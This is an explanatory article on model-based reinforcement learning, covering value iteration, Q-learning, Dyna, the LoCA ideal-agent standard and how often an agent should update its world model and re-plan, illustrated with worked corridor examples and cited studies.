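# The ideal model-based reinforcement-learning agent: how it should behave, and why it should update its world model after every observation

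## What is model-based reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, can learn by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, or model for short, which predicts what its actions will lead to, and it uses these predictions to choose its actions. Model-free methods learn the value of actions directly from experience, without a world model. Some researchers judge real methods of both kinds against an idealised model-based agent, which can predict the outcome of any sequence of actions and makes a new plan after every observation.

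### States, actions and rewards

Most of the theory is based on the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. Operations researchers developed it in the 1950s. A small example is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A robot starts in cell 1 and can try to move left or right. The floor is slippery, so a move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot stays where it was. If it moves left in cell 1, it bumps against the wall and stays there. The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 4, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step.

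The state, s, is the cell the robot occupies. The actions, a, are left and right, and the reward, r, is the number the robot receives after each step. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. For this to hold, the state must include everything that affects those probabilities. If the robot's battery ran down as it moved, and a weak battery made it slip more often, the state would have to include the charge as well as the cell. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) starts from the more general case, where the agent receives only observations and has to build an internal state from them. The corridor is a simpler case because the robot observes the whole state.

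The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the goal on its third step scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a slower robot scores less. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. With the same γ, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10.

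A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, for instance "always go right". A value function, V(s), gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state under a given policy. If the robot always tries to go right, cell 1 is worth about 0.75. If it flips a coin between left and right at every step, the same cell is worth about 0.36. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state, and in the corridor that policy is to go right everywhere. The question is how an agent that starts out knowing nothing about the corridor could work that out.

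### The two parts of a world model

A world model of such a process has two parts. The transition probabilities, P(s′|s,a), are the chances that action a in state s leads to each state s′. The expected reward, R(s,a), is the average reward for taking action a in state s. In the corridor, P(3|2,right) is 0.8, P(2|2,right) is 0.2, and R(3,right) is 0.8, because the move from cell 3 into the goal earns a reward of 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8.

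The agent can estimate both by keeping count. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the first:

P(s′|s,a) ≈ n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a)

where n(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and n(s,a,s′) is how many of those times it ended up in s′. If the robot has tried to go right from cell 2 ten times, reached cell 3 on eight of them and slipped on the other two, its estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. For R(s,a) it averages the rewards it received. It need not store them all, since it can correct the running average after the nth reward:

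new average = old average + (1/n) × (reward − old average)

The factor 1/n shrinks with each observation, so the hundredth observation shifts the estimate by only a hundredth of the prediction error. This works well when the world stays the same, but when it may change, a common remedy is to replace 1/n with a fixed fraction so that recent observations always carry more weight than old ones.

Counting outcomes in a table works only when there are few enough states to list. The table grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state, so for camera images or a robot's joints, researchers train a neural network to make the predictions. The network can also predict the result of an action in a state the agent has never encountered, though the prediction may be wrong.

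Moerland and colleagues define a model as *reversible access* to the dynamics. The agent can try an action in the model, return to the same state, and try another, and it can do this for any state and in any order. In the real corridor, a robot that has left cell 2 has to travel back before it can try another action there.

### Planning by value iteration

Planning means using the model to work out which action is best, without acting in the world. The classic method is value iteration, which Richard Bellman published in 1957. It relies on a consistency condition: under the best policy, a state is worth the immediate reward of its best action plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. Value iteration turns this condition into an instruction. Begin with a guess for every state, usually zero, and then replace each value by

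V(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)]

where the sum runs over all the possible next states s′. One pass through all the states is a sweep.

Suppose the robot has a correct model of the corridor. The run ends in cell 4, so V(4) stays at 0. In the first sweep, all the old values are 0, so only immediate reward matters. Going right from cell 3 gives 0.8 and every other choice gives 0, so V(3) becomes 0.8 while V(1) and V(2) stay at 0.

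The second sweep uses the values from the first. For cell 3, going right gives 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.944, where the extra 0.144 comes from the chance of slipping and trying again. Going left gives only 0.144, so the maximum is 0.944. For cell 2, going right gives 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.576, and going left gives 0. Cell 1 stays at 0 because its neighbours had a value of 0 after the first sweep.

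| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| After sweep 2 | 0 | 0.576 | 0.944 |
| After sweep 3 | 0.415 | 0.783 | 0.970 |
| In the limit | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.976 |

The reward's effect on the values spreads back one cell per sweep, and by the third sweep the values favor moving right from every cell. The values then converge because each sweep reduces the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. To choose an action, the robot looks one step ahead from its current cell and takes the action with the highest bracketed total.

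The order of the updates matters. Had the robot worked from right to left and used each new value at once, the first sweep would have carried the reward to cell 1. In a refinement called prioritised sweeping, when the value of one state changes, the agent next updates the states that lead into it and works backwards from there. Large problems require this kind of selective updating. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, so a computer that updated a million of them every second would need about three million years for a single sweep.

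### Learning without a model

The usual dividing line between the two families appears in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011): model-based methods first build an estimate of the decision process and then solve it, while model-free methods never compute such an estimate. The best known of the latter is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a number Q(s,a) for each state and action, an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. After each real step, from s to s′ with reward r, it makes one correction:

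Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The step size α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. The update uses no transition probabilities, because the world supplies the next state. Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan published in 1994, differs from Q-learning only in using the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the value of the best available action.

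Suppose a Q-learning robot in the corridor has α = 0.5 and all its estimates at zero, and happens to reach the goal without slipping on each of its first three runs. On the first run, the steps from cells 1 and 2 change nothing, because they give no reward and lead to cells whose estimates are still zero. The last step raises Q(3,right) to 0.5. On the second run, the step from cell 2 leads to a cell with a positive estimate, so Q(2,right) rises to 0.225. Q(1,right) stays at zero until the third run, when it rises to about 0.10. The effect of the reward spreads back one cell per run, much as it spread one cell per sweep in value iteration, but here each stage requires a real trip down the corridor.

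Suppose instead that every run after the first starts in cell 3, and the robot always goes right. Q(3,right) climbs until it hovers around its correct value of 0.98. Q(1,right) and Q(2,right) stay at zero, because the robot never again takes a step from those cells. If it is then put back in cell 1, it has no reason to prefer right to left. A model-based robot with the same experience has recorded that going right leads from cell 1 to cell 2 and from cell 2 to cell 3, so value iteration gives it the correct choice in both cells without another visit to either.

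Some model-free methods pass a reward back over several steps at once. They would have credited all three cells on the first run, so they learn faster, but they still assign credit only along paths the agent has travelled. Despite this limit, in an unchanging world Q-learning provably reaches the correct values eventually, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size on a suitable schedule.

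### Replay and imagination

An agent can learn more from its past experience without building an explicit model, by storing that experience in a replay buffer and training on it repeatedly. The buffer is usually a long list of records of the form (state, action, reward, next state), from which the agent draws at random. Consecutive experiences closely resemble each other, which tends to destabilise the training of neural networks, and the random draws break up that resemblance. Long-Ji Lin studied the technique in 1992, and it became standard after DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from screen images, used it in 2015. Methods other than Q-learning can also use a replay buffer, and Murphy describes it as a source from which an agent can learn its policy, its value function and, if it has one, its world model.

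Replay makes the distinction between model-free and model-based methods less clear. If the robot repeatedly applies the Q-learning update to the three records from its first lucky run, its estimates for going right settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Value iteration gives the same three numbers if the robot first builds a model by counting those records, since every move in them succeeded. Both sets of estimates are a little too high because the records contain no slips. Moerland and colleagues therefore regard a replay buffer as a kind of tabular model that stores the raw data instead of the counts.

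Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, makes the model explicit and trains on what it predicts. In its simplest version the agent repeats four steps:

1. Act in the world and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Apply the Q-learning update to this real transition.
3. Record the transition in the model.
4. Several times over, pick a state and action from the past, ask the model what would follow, and apply the same update to the imagined transition.

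In the corridor, the first run raises Q(3,right) to 0.5. Before the second run begins, an imagined step from cell 2 raises that cell's estimate to 0.225, and then one from cell 1 raises its estimate to 0.10. The agent picks imagined steps at random, so some will be wasted, but they use only computing time and can greatly reduce the real experience it needs. In a standard demonstration on a maze of 47 cells, an agent without imagined steps needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. With five imagined steps per real step it needed about five runs, and with fifty it needed three.

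This simple Dyna closely resembles replay, since its model just returns the last outcome it recorded for each state and action. The two differ when the world changes. After the robot bumps into a new wall between cells 2 and 3, Dyna's model replaces the old outcome for that move with the new one, whereas a replay buffer adds the new record to the old ones and keeps sampling from all of them.

### When does the planning happen?

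Dyna plans in the background. It uses imagined transitions to gradually improve a stored value function for states throughout the environment, so the agent only has to look up the best action when it acts. An agent can instead plan each time it has to make a decision. It starts from its current state, uses the model to look ahead along various courses of action, takes the first step of the best one, and plans again from the state it reaches. Chess programs plan this way, as did AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo simulated many continuations from the current position and concentrated on the moves that had turned out well so far.

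A robot in cell 1 that looks only two moves ahead finds no reward, so it needs to look a third move ahead or estimate the value of cell 3. Many systems therefore combine search with a learned value function that scores the positions where the search stops. Among agents with learned neural-network models, MuZero and PlaNet plan when choosing each action, while Dreamer trains its policy in the background on experience simulated by its model.

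Moerland and colleagues use the term "model-based reinforcement learning" only for methods that store a value function or policy covering the whole environment. This excludes an agent that learns a model and uses it only to look ahead. Many writers include such agents, and their broader usage is more convenient for comparing agents by behavior, because an observer cannot see what an agent has stored.

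The timing of planning affects how soon an agent's behaviour reflects new information. An agent that plans at the moment of decision uses a correction to its model in its next choice, provided its search reaches the part of the model that changed. An agent that plans in the background chooses actions faster, but it keeps acting on its old value estimates until enough simulated updates have propagated the change back to its current state.

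## What would an ideal model-based agent do, and how would its behaviour show it?

In an ideal agent, new information would immediately affect every decision. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, described such an agent as a standard for judging real learning methods. They started from a hypothesis in neuroscience that the brain has separate systems for making decisions, with a habitual system that favours actions that led to reward in the past and a deliberative system that compares the possible outcomes of the actions available now.

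Their ideal agent is a perfected version of the deliberative system. It can accurately predict the observations and rewards that would follow any hypothetical sequence of actions, and from these predictions it works out the best action to take now. Each new observation updates its model, and it reasons afresh before every action. As a loop:

```
start with a model M and observe the current state s
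repeat:
    for every possible sequence of actions from s:
        use M to predict the states and rewards that would follow
        add up the discounted rewards
    a = the first action of the sequence with the highest total
    carry out a, then observe the reward r and the next state s'
    update M with (s, a, r, s')
    s = s'
```

If outcomes are partly random, the agent compares average total reward, though a plan that allows for different outcomes could do better than any fixed sequence of actions. The loop resembles the older certainty-equivalence approach, in which an agent estimates a model and solves it as if it were true. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) identifies the main difficulty as the computation needed to solve the whole decision process again after each experience.

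### Why the loop is not a practical recipe

To predict accurately for *any* sequence of actions, a model has to predict the results of actions the agent has rarely or never taken. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes "counterfactual collapse", where a model predicts plausible futures but fails to distinguish between actions with different consequences. In its experiments on five classes of model, scores for how well models distinguished such actions had a correlation of at least 0.94 with planning success.

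*Should Models Be Accurate?* (2022) argues that agents can't learn a fully accurate model and don't need one. A cruder model that gives the same values as an accurate one leads to the same plan. But two models that give the same values for one set of rewards may give different values when the rewards change, so an agent that has to handle new goals needs a more accurate model than an agent with a single fixed task.

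Even with a perfect model, the agent still has to choose among possible action sequences. With 4 actions and 10 steps there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, and with 20 steps there are about a trillion. In a small world, value iteration avoids evaluating every sequence separately because many sequences pass through the same states. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves, each sweep evaluates only 400 combinations of cell and move, so ten sweeps take 4,000 evaluations. When there are too many states to list, the agent has to evaluate only a sample of the sequences.

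Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how badly this can go. In their example, one action moves the agent along a chain towards a reward, and every other action traps it for good. If the agent has a perfect model and tries m random sequences of n steps, with A actions to choose from, its chance of finding a sequence that avoids the trap is

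1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

If a planner chooses among 10 actions at each step and samples 1,000 action sequences at random, the chance that it samples a given sequence, such as the best one, is about 0.63 for three steps and one in ten million for ten steps. Real planners do better because a learned policy guides their sampling, but they often look only about three steps ahead and use a value function to estimate the return from later steps.

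Chang and colleagues also found that planning with a good model does not always help. They added search to MR.Q, an agent introduced in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025). MR.Q learns to predict the next state and reward, but only to improve its internal representation of the world, not to plan. Search made MR.Q perform worse, although the same search procedure helped another agent whose model was about equally accurate. The search favoured actions unlike those in the value function's training data, and the value function overestimated their value. Performance improved when the researchers trained several value functions and used the lowest estimate.

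### The signs of ideal behaviour

Van Seijen and colleagues single out one behavioural sign, which is how quickly new information changes the policy throughout the environment. Several other signs follow from their description.

**A local observation changes distant decisions at once.** Imagine a corridor of nine cells with a dry floor, so that every move succeeds. A robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel to cell 1, at the left end, and 3 for delivering it to cell 9, at the right end. Either delivery ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going right is best from every cell from 2 to 8. Even from cell 2, going right is worth 3 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.59, while going left is worth 1.

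The reward on the right then drops to 0.4. The robot makes one more delivery there and records the new reward in its model. Going left is now best from every cell, even cell 8, where the trip back is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The ideal robot therefore goes left wherever its next run starts, although it has seen nothing new outside the right-hand end.

After the same delivery, a fully trained Q-learning robot corrects only its estimate for going right from cell 8, so it still goes right in cells 2 to 7. If its step size is 0.5, it then starts moving back and forth between cells 7 and 8, because its estimates for both cells still reflect the old reward.

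"At once" means as soon as the model has changed. If the model's reward estimate moves only halfway towards each new reward, the robot needs five deliveries on the right before it plans to go left from every cell. The first delivery lowers the estimate to 1.7, which changes the decision only in cell 2, the cell furthest from the changed reward.

**The agent can pursue a new goal without more practice.** If the robot has to deliver to cell 4 instead, its knowledge of how moves change its position is still correct. It only has to plan again once it knows about the new reward. A Q-learning robot has to relearn its estimates by trial and error, because each one depends on both the reward and the route to it.

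Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested this with a simulated dot that moved between two rooms. They trained a model on 3 million recorded moves, without rewards, and used it to plan routes to a goal. To make the dot flee from a pursuer, they reversed the sign of the planning score, so that the planner maximised the distance it had previously minimised. Without further training, the planner evaded the pursuer better than HILP, the only model-free method in the study that could attempt the task. The other methods could aim for any given goal but not away from one.

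In a separate test with new maze layouts, the planner could handle them after training on as few as five layouts, while the model-free methods failed. But it had no general advantage on familiar tasks. With plenty of good data and the same rooms and task, the planner reached the goal in about 80% of trials, compared with 86% to 100% for the model-free methods.

**When the ideal agent sees that a wall blocks its route, it takes a detour at its next decision.** It removes the blocked route from its model and plans another. A model-free agent that bumps into the wall lowers its estimate for that one move, but its estimates for the surrounding cells still lead it back to the same place.

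De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) found this difference in simulations reported in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*. They removed sections from the floor of a 10-by-10 maze to create 25 layouts, and ran ten trials on each. When a gap cut off the learned route, the model-free agents stayed in the same region and often failed if the way round first led away from the goal. The model-based agents generally chose better routes, but made some poor choices early on because they first had to discover where the gaps were.

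**Past habits do not bias later choices, provided the model is accurate.** Suppose a robot in a row of cells learns to predict where each move will leave it after one further move, and it nearly always goes right. If it considers going left from cell 5, it will usually predict that it will end up back in cell 5, because it usually goes right next. If the best reward later moves to the left end, these predictions give it no reason to go there. A model that predicts one step at a time avoids this problem, because the agent can combine the predictions into sequences of moves it has never carried out.

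Van Seijen and colleagues compared such models in a small grid. They calculated lost training steps by weighting each step by the share of test runs that the agent failed at that stage. On a single task, the agent lost about 34,500 steps with a five-step model and about 43,000 with a one-step model, so the habit-dependent predictions helped. After a local change in reward, it lost about 34,800 steps with the five-step model and only 1,700 with the one-step model.

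Sarsa, a model-free method, learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, including random exploratory ones, so the agent's past habits directly affect what it learns. Q-learning, also model-free, avoids this direct effect, but it still learns only about actions the agent has taken.

The condition about accuracy matters because an agent's habits also determine what data it collects. When Sobal and colleagues trained their model on recordings in which the dot never went through the door between the rooms, the planner's success rate fell from 80% to 34%. Most of the model-free methods did even worse, though HILP succeeded every time.

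**After a change, the only reward an agent has to lose is what it loses while observing the change.** In the nine-cell corridor, the ideal robot loses reward only on the run when it discovers the fall in reward. If it starts that run in cell 5, it earns a discounted 0.29 on the right when it could have earned 0.73 on the left. The Q-learning robot keeps losing reward on later runs while its estimates adjust.

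This assumes that the agent observes the change. If the reward on the left had risen to 10 instead, a robot that always took the action its model rated highest would have kept going right and never observed the change, which is why exploration needs separate treatment. In their test, van Seijen and colleagues first train the agent in the changed area so that it doesn't have to discover the change during the evaluation, and an ideal agent would therefore score a loss of zero.

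### Why define the standard by behaviour?

Researchers can look for these signs in an agent's behaviour without knowing how it works inside. Van Seijen and colleagues prefer this approach because artificial agents combine learning and planning in so many ways that labelling an agent "model-based" or "model-free" can stop being useful. Very different internal processes can also produce similar behaviour.

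Vanseijen and Sutton (2015) proved in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay* that a model-based method for evaluating a policy and a model-free method with replay can produce exactly the same sequence of value functions, so an observer who saw only those value functions could not tell which method had produced them.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) explain in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that a replay buffer, unlike a learned model, cannot provide the outcome of an untried action or be used to plan from a state it does not contain.

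Behaviour can sometimes reveal what an agent has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals with several stages, its policy must contain a world model that an observer can extract. They do this by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Its first action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and enough such choices pin down the transition probabilities. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

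√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of stages in the goals, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Suppose the agent handles goals of up to 101 stages, and its chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. If a move succeeds with probability 0.8, an observer could then estimate that probability to within about 0.06.

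The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because even their optimal behaviour gives no useful information about the transition probabilities. It also assumes that the environment stays the same. An agent could therefore have an accurate model in this sense and still be slow to revise its behaviour when the environment changes. Van Seijen and colleagues want to measure the ability to adapt quickly to such changes.

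They also ignore how long an agent takes to think, although neuroscientists sometimes use decision time as a clue to how a person or animal is choosing. They do not explain this choice, but it fits their aim of measuring how much *experience* an agent needs before it behaves well. An agent that recalculates its whole value function after every observation and one that searches ahead from its current state count as equally good if they choose the same actions. Their computing times can still differ greatly. Evaluating the planner took Sobal and colleagues about 100 times as long as evaluating the model-free methods.

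### Why is learning speed on a single task a poor measure?

Model-based methods are often compared by sample efficiency, the amount of experience an agent needs to learn one task. Van Seijen and colleagues object that this measure combines the benefits of a model with those of other abilities, especially representation learning (finding a useful internal description of the state, for example by ignoring irrelevant details) and exploration. For example, traditional model-based methods for small worlds usually come with strong exploration strategies, which give them a huge advantage when rewards are rare, regardless of how well they plan.

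An experiment in a grid of 100 cells showed the effect of representation. While learning a task, an agent that learned a model and planned with value iteration lost about 7,300 training steps, and an agent using a multi-step version of Sarsa lost about 30,100. The researchers then gave the planner a poor representation by adding an irrelevant random variable that multiplied the number of states by five. Its loss rose to about 33,000 steps, so by learning speed alone it looked slightly worse than Sarsa. But after a local change in reward, the planner adapted without any loss, even with the irrelevant variable, while Sarsa lost about 14,900 steps.

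Model-based methods can also learn a task equally fast but differ in how well they adapt when it changes. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) compared three simple methods that learned a first task about equally fast. When the reward then changed in one area, only one method found the new optimal policy using only experience from that area. Wan and colleagues also question whether a model should speed up learning on a single task at all, since learning a policy directly may take no longer than learning a model and planning with it.

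Results on Atari games support their doubt. In 2019 the model-based program SimPLe appeared to learn far more efficiently than Rainbow DQN, a model-free program with a replay buffer. Van Hasselt and colleagues made a few changes to Rainbow DQN, mainly to make it learn from replay sooner and more often. The changed version matched SimPLe's score after 70,000 interactions per game, whereas SimPLe had used 102,400. After 100,000 it scored about 25% higher. It did better in 17 of the 26 games, and it trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined ones. The original comparison had depended heavily on how the researchers tuned Rainbow DQN.

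More recent evidence points to representation learning. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared MR.Q with Newt, an agent that plans with a learned world model. Each agent trained on 200 tasks at once. After 2 million steps, MR.Q had a normalised score of 0.11 and Newt had 0.08, although they finished at similar levels. In smaller groups of tasks, a plain model-free agent without MR.Q's predictive training also matched or beat Newt, but it did worse than MR.Q in three of the four groups. Learning to predict therefore helped MR.Q even though it never used the predictions to plan.

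Van Seijen and colleagues expect a model to bring real savings when an agent can reuse it for several tasks. But on 28 tasks new to both agents, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt 0.55 after 200,000 steps of further training on each task. This is weak evidence against their expectation, because the tasks differed in their dynamics as well as their rewards, so much of what Newt's model had learned may not have applied to them.

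## Why should the agent update its model after every observation, and when can it wait?

The ideal agent can usually correct its model after each observation with little computation, but planning again can mean recalculating the value of every state, so planning less often can save computation. Some agents also leave their model unchanged for long periods, which has much worse consequences than planning less often.

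### A blocked corridor

Suppose a robot knows that a corridor leads to its goal in 10 steps, and that another route from the same starting point takes 20. Its moves never fail by chance. Then a barrier blocks the corridor after the fifth step, and the robot can discover it only by bumping into it. Each episode (one run from the start) ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Four robots face the barrier with the same model and the same plan of ten forward moves.

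The first robot updates its model and re-plans after every step. It takes five steps, bumps into the barrier on the sixth, records that the way is blocked, and makes a new plan. It walks five steps back and 20 around the barrier, so it reaches the goal in 31 steps.

The second also updates after every step, but it finishes each ten-action plan before making another. It pushes against the barrier four more times before turning back, and needs 35 steps. The delay is small because the plan is short. If the corridor were 40 steps long and the robot committed to all 40, it would push 34 more times.

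The third robot re-plans after every step but updates its model only between episodes. At the barrier, its old model still predicts that moving forward will succeed, so every new plan begins with that move. It pushes 95 times before the episode ends, then updates its model and takes the other route from the next episode on. The fourth robot re-plans just as often with a model that never changes, and it never reaches the goal again.

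| Updates its model | Re-plans | First episode | Later episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Every step | 31 steps | 20 steps |
| Every step | After 10 actions | 35 steps | 20 steps |
| Between episodes | Every step | Fails | 20 steps |
| Never | Every step | Fails | Fails |

Frequent re-planning didn't help the last two robots, but it does help when a robot ends up somewhere its plan didn't predict. Engineers rely on it in model predictive control (MPC), where the controller carries out only the first part of each short plan before planning again. If a robot slips and ends up a cell short, the next plan starts from the cell it actually reached, even if the model is frozen. But re-planning can't fix a model that wrongly predicts what a move does. The agent has to update the model itself, which is why some recent systems, such as AdaJEPA, keep adjusting a trained model while they use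 it.

### How far should one observation move the model?

The first robot's 31 steps assume that one bump is enough to convince it that the way is blocked. Suppose instead that it estimates probabilities by counting, and has already passed that spot 100 times. After one bump, its estimate of the chance of getting through is 100/101, so the best plan is to try again.

After k bumps the estimate is 100/(100 + k), and the expected number of attempts needed to get through is 1 + k/100. From the barrier, the corridor then seems to take 1 + k/100 steps plus four more, while going back and round takes 25. The robot turns back only when

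1 + k/100 + 4 > 25

which means after 2,001 bumps. With a limit of 100 steps, it fails eleven episodes in a row. By the twelfth it has recorded 1,045 bumps, and the corridor finally looks worse than the other route from the starting point. This robot updated and re-planned after every single step.

The size of the update matters for rewards too. Suppose one goal has always paid 4 and an equally distant rival pays 2, and then the first goal's reward drops to 1. (These are the rewards van Seijen and colleagues use in their test.) The robot should switch once its estimate for the first goal falls below 2. If it moves its estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reward, the estimate after n new observations is

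1 + 3(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.2, the estimate falls below 2 after 5 observations, and with α = 0.02, after 55. If the robot instead keeps a plain average that already contains 1,000 old rewards, the estimate after n new observations is (4,000 + n)/(1,000 + n), which falls below 2 after 2,001 observations.

A large step size makes the estimate noisier. When the true average is constant but individual rewards vary, the estimate's standard deviation is √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single reward, where α is the step size.

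| Rule | New observations before switching | Noise left in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.2 | 5 | 33% |
| Step size 0.02 | 55 | 10% |
| Average with 1,000 old rewards | 2,001 | 3% |

Suppose the first goal still pays 4 on average, but individual payments have a standard deviation of 3. With a step size of 0.2, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1 and falls below 2 about 2% of the time by chance. With a step size of 0.02, this practically never happens. A false alarm can also last, because a robot that has switched to the rival no longer collects evidence about the first goal.

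Each rule contains an assumption about the world. A plain average is best if nothing ever changes, and a fixed step size suits a world that drifts. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking changing quantities, gives the best step size for a steady random drift. If the quantity drifts by a standard deviation of w between observations, and each observation has noise of standard deviation σ, then α should satisfy

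α² / (1 − α) = w² / σ²

If the drift is a tenth of the noise, the best step size α is about 0.095. As the drift goes to zero, so does α.

A sudden barrier fits neither assumption. Ideally, the robot should notice that its old data about that spot no longer apply, and discard only those data. Neural-network models have a similar problem, because training on stale data from a replay buffer biases their predictions towards how the world was before it changed.

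When van Seijen and colleagues made the step size of their planner's model ten times smaller, the planner lost about 78,800 training steps on a new task instead of 7,300. After a local change, however, it lost none with either step size. The agent trains in the changed area before the test begins, so the test doesn't measure how long the correction took.

### Why would anyone want to re-plan less often?

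One reason to wait is computing time. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied the smallest possible change to a problem, which moves some probability from one outcome of a single action to another. They proved that, in the worst case, updating even an approximate value of the starting state after such a change takes time almost proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the length of an episode, which is hardly faster than solving the problem again from scratch. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that is stronger than P ≠ NP.

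This is a worst case, and methods such as prioritised sweeping often do much better. Papadimitriou and Peng also found that adding a new action takes far less time than altering an old one. The time needed to add an action depends on the episode length and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states.

Even with enough computing power, an agent can't always change its behaviour as often as it processes data. Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, give the example of medical treatment, where experts may have to approve each new policy before anyone can use it. In the search for new materials, each policy change can require fabricating new samples and setting up new experiments.

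### Re-planning on a schedule

If the world never changes, an agent can plan rarely. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) describes the best-known example, UCRL2, an algorithm for small worlds with unknown dynamics. UCRL2 counts every outcome as it occurs but computes a new policy only when one of its counts has doubled. It keeps a policy until it reaches a state where it has taken the policy's chosen action as many times since the last plan as it had before that plan.

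Doubling is a sensible trigger because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Doubling the data cuts the error by about 30%, while adding a few observations to a thousand hardly changes the estimate. UCRL2 plans with the most favourable model that is statistically compatible with its observations, so it keeps trying actions it has little data on.

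With S states and A actions, the algorithm computes at most

SA log₂(8T/SA)

policies in T steps. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves, that is about 5,700 policies in a million steps, where the ideal agent would have planned a million times.

Jaksch and his co-authors measured the cost by the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with an optimal policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

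34 DS √(AT log(T/δ))

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and D is the diameter, the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, the total loss grows with the square root of T, so four times as many steps only double it, and the loss per step shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can avoid this square root in the worst case, even if it plans at every step.

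The constants in the bound are large, however. In a 10-by-10 grid where every move succeeds, the diameter is 18. With δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the total reward available until the agent has taken about 450 billion steps. The actual losses may be far smaller. The theorem establishes the growth rate, but the constants may matter more for a robot with a short working life.

The guarantee also requires the world to stay fixed. Suppose UCRL2 controlled the robot in the blocked corridor, without the 100-step limit, and the barrier appeared just after a re-plan, when the robot had passed the spot 100 times. It would plan again after 100 bumps, when it would still estimate an even chance of getting through, and then at 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 total attempts. Going by its averages alone, it would turn back only at the last of these plans, after 3,100 bumps, and its preference for favourable models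 would delay it further. With the same averages and a new plan at every step, the robot needed 2,001 bumps, so most of the delay comes from the averaging and a smaller part from the schedule.

Jaksch and colleagues' remedy is to discard all the data at intervals. If the world goes through ℓ different versions in T steps, the algorithm should restart roughly every (T/ℓ)^(2/3) steps. For eight versions in a million steps, that means 400 restarts, one every 2,500 steps. The regret then grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T, and the schedule has to be set using ℓ. Restarting is also a crude response to a local change, because the robot discards its data on the whole building when only one corridor has closed.

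### How few policy changes are enough?

Bai and colleagues separate learning from acting, which fits the lesson of the blocked corridor. Their Q-learning agent keeps two copies of its estimates. It updates the running copy after every step and chooses actions from a delayed copy, which it refreshes less often. With ten-step episodes, it refreshes the delayed copy after every visit to a given state and action for about the first 1,000 visits. After that, it waits until the number of visits has grown by about 0.45%, which is about every five visits at first and every 450 after 100,000 visits.

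Switching cost is the number of decisions that differ between each policy and the next, added up over training. With S states and K episodes of H steps, an agent that is free to change every decision after each episode could reach a switching cost of HS(K − 1). With the delayed copy, the switching cost grows only with the logarithm of K, and the regret bound is of the same order as for the original algorithm. If there are A actions, any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero must make a number of switches at least proportional to HSA, because it has to try every action.

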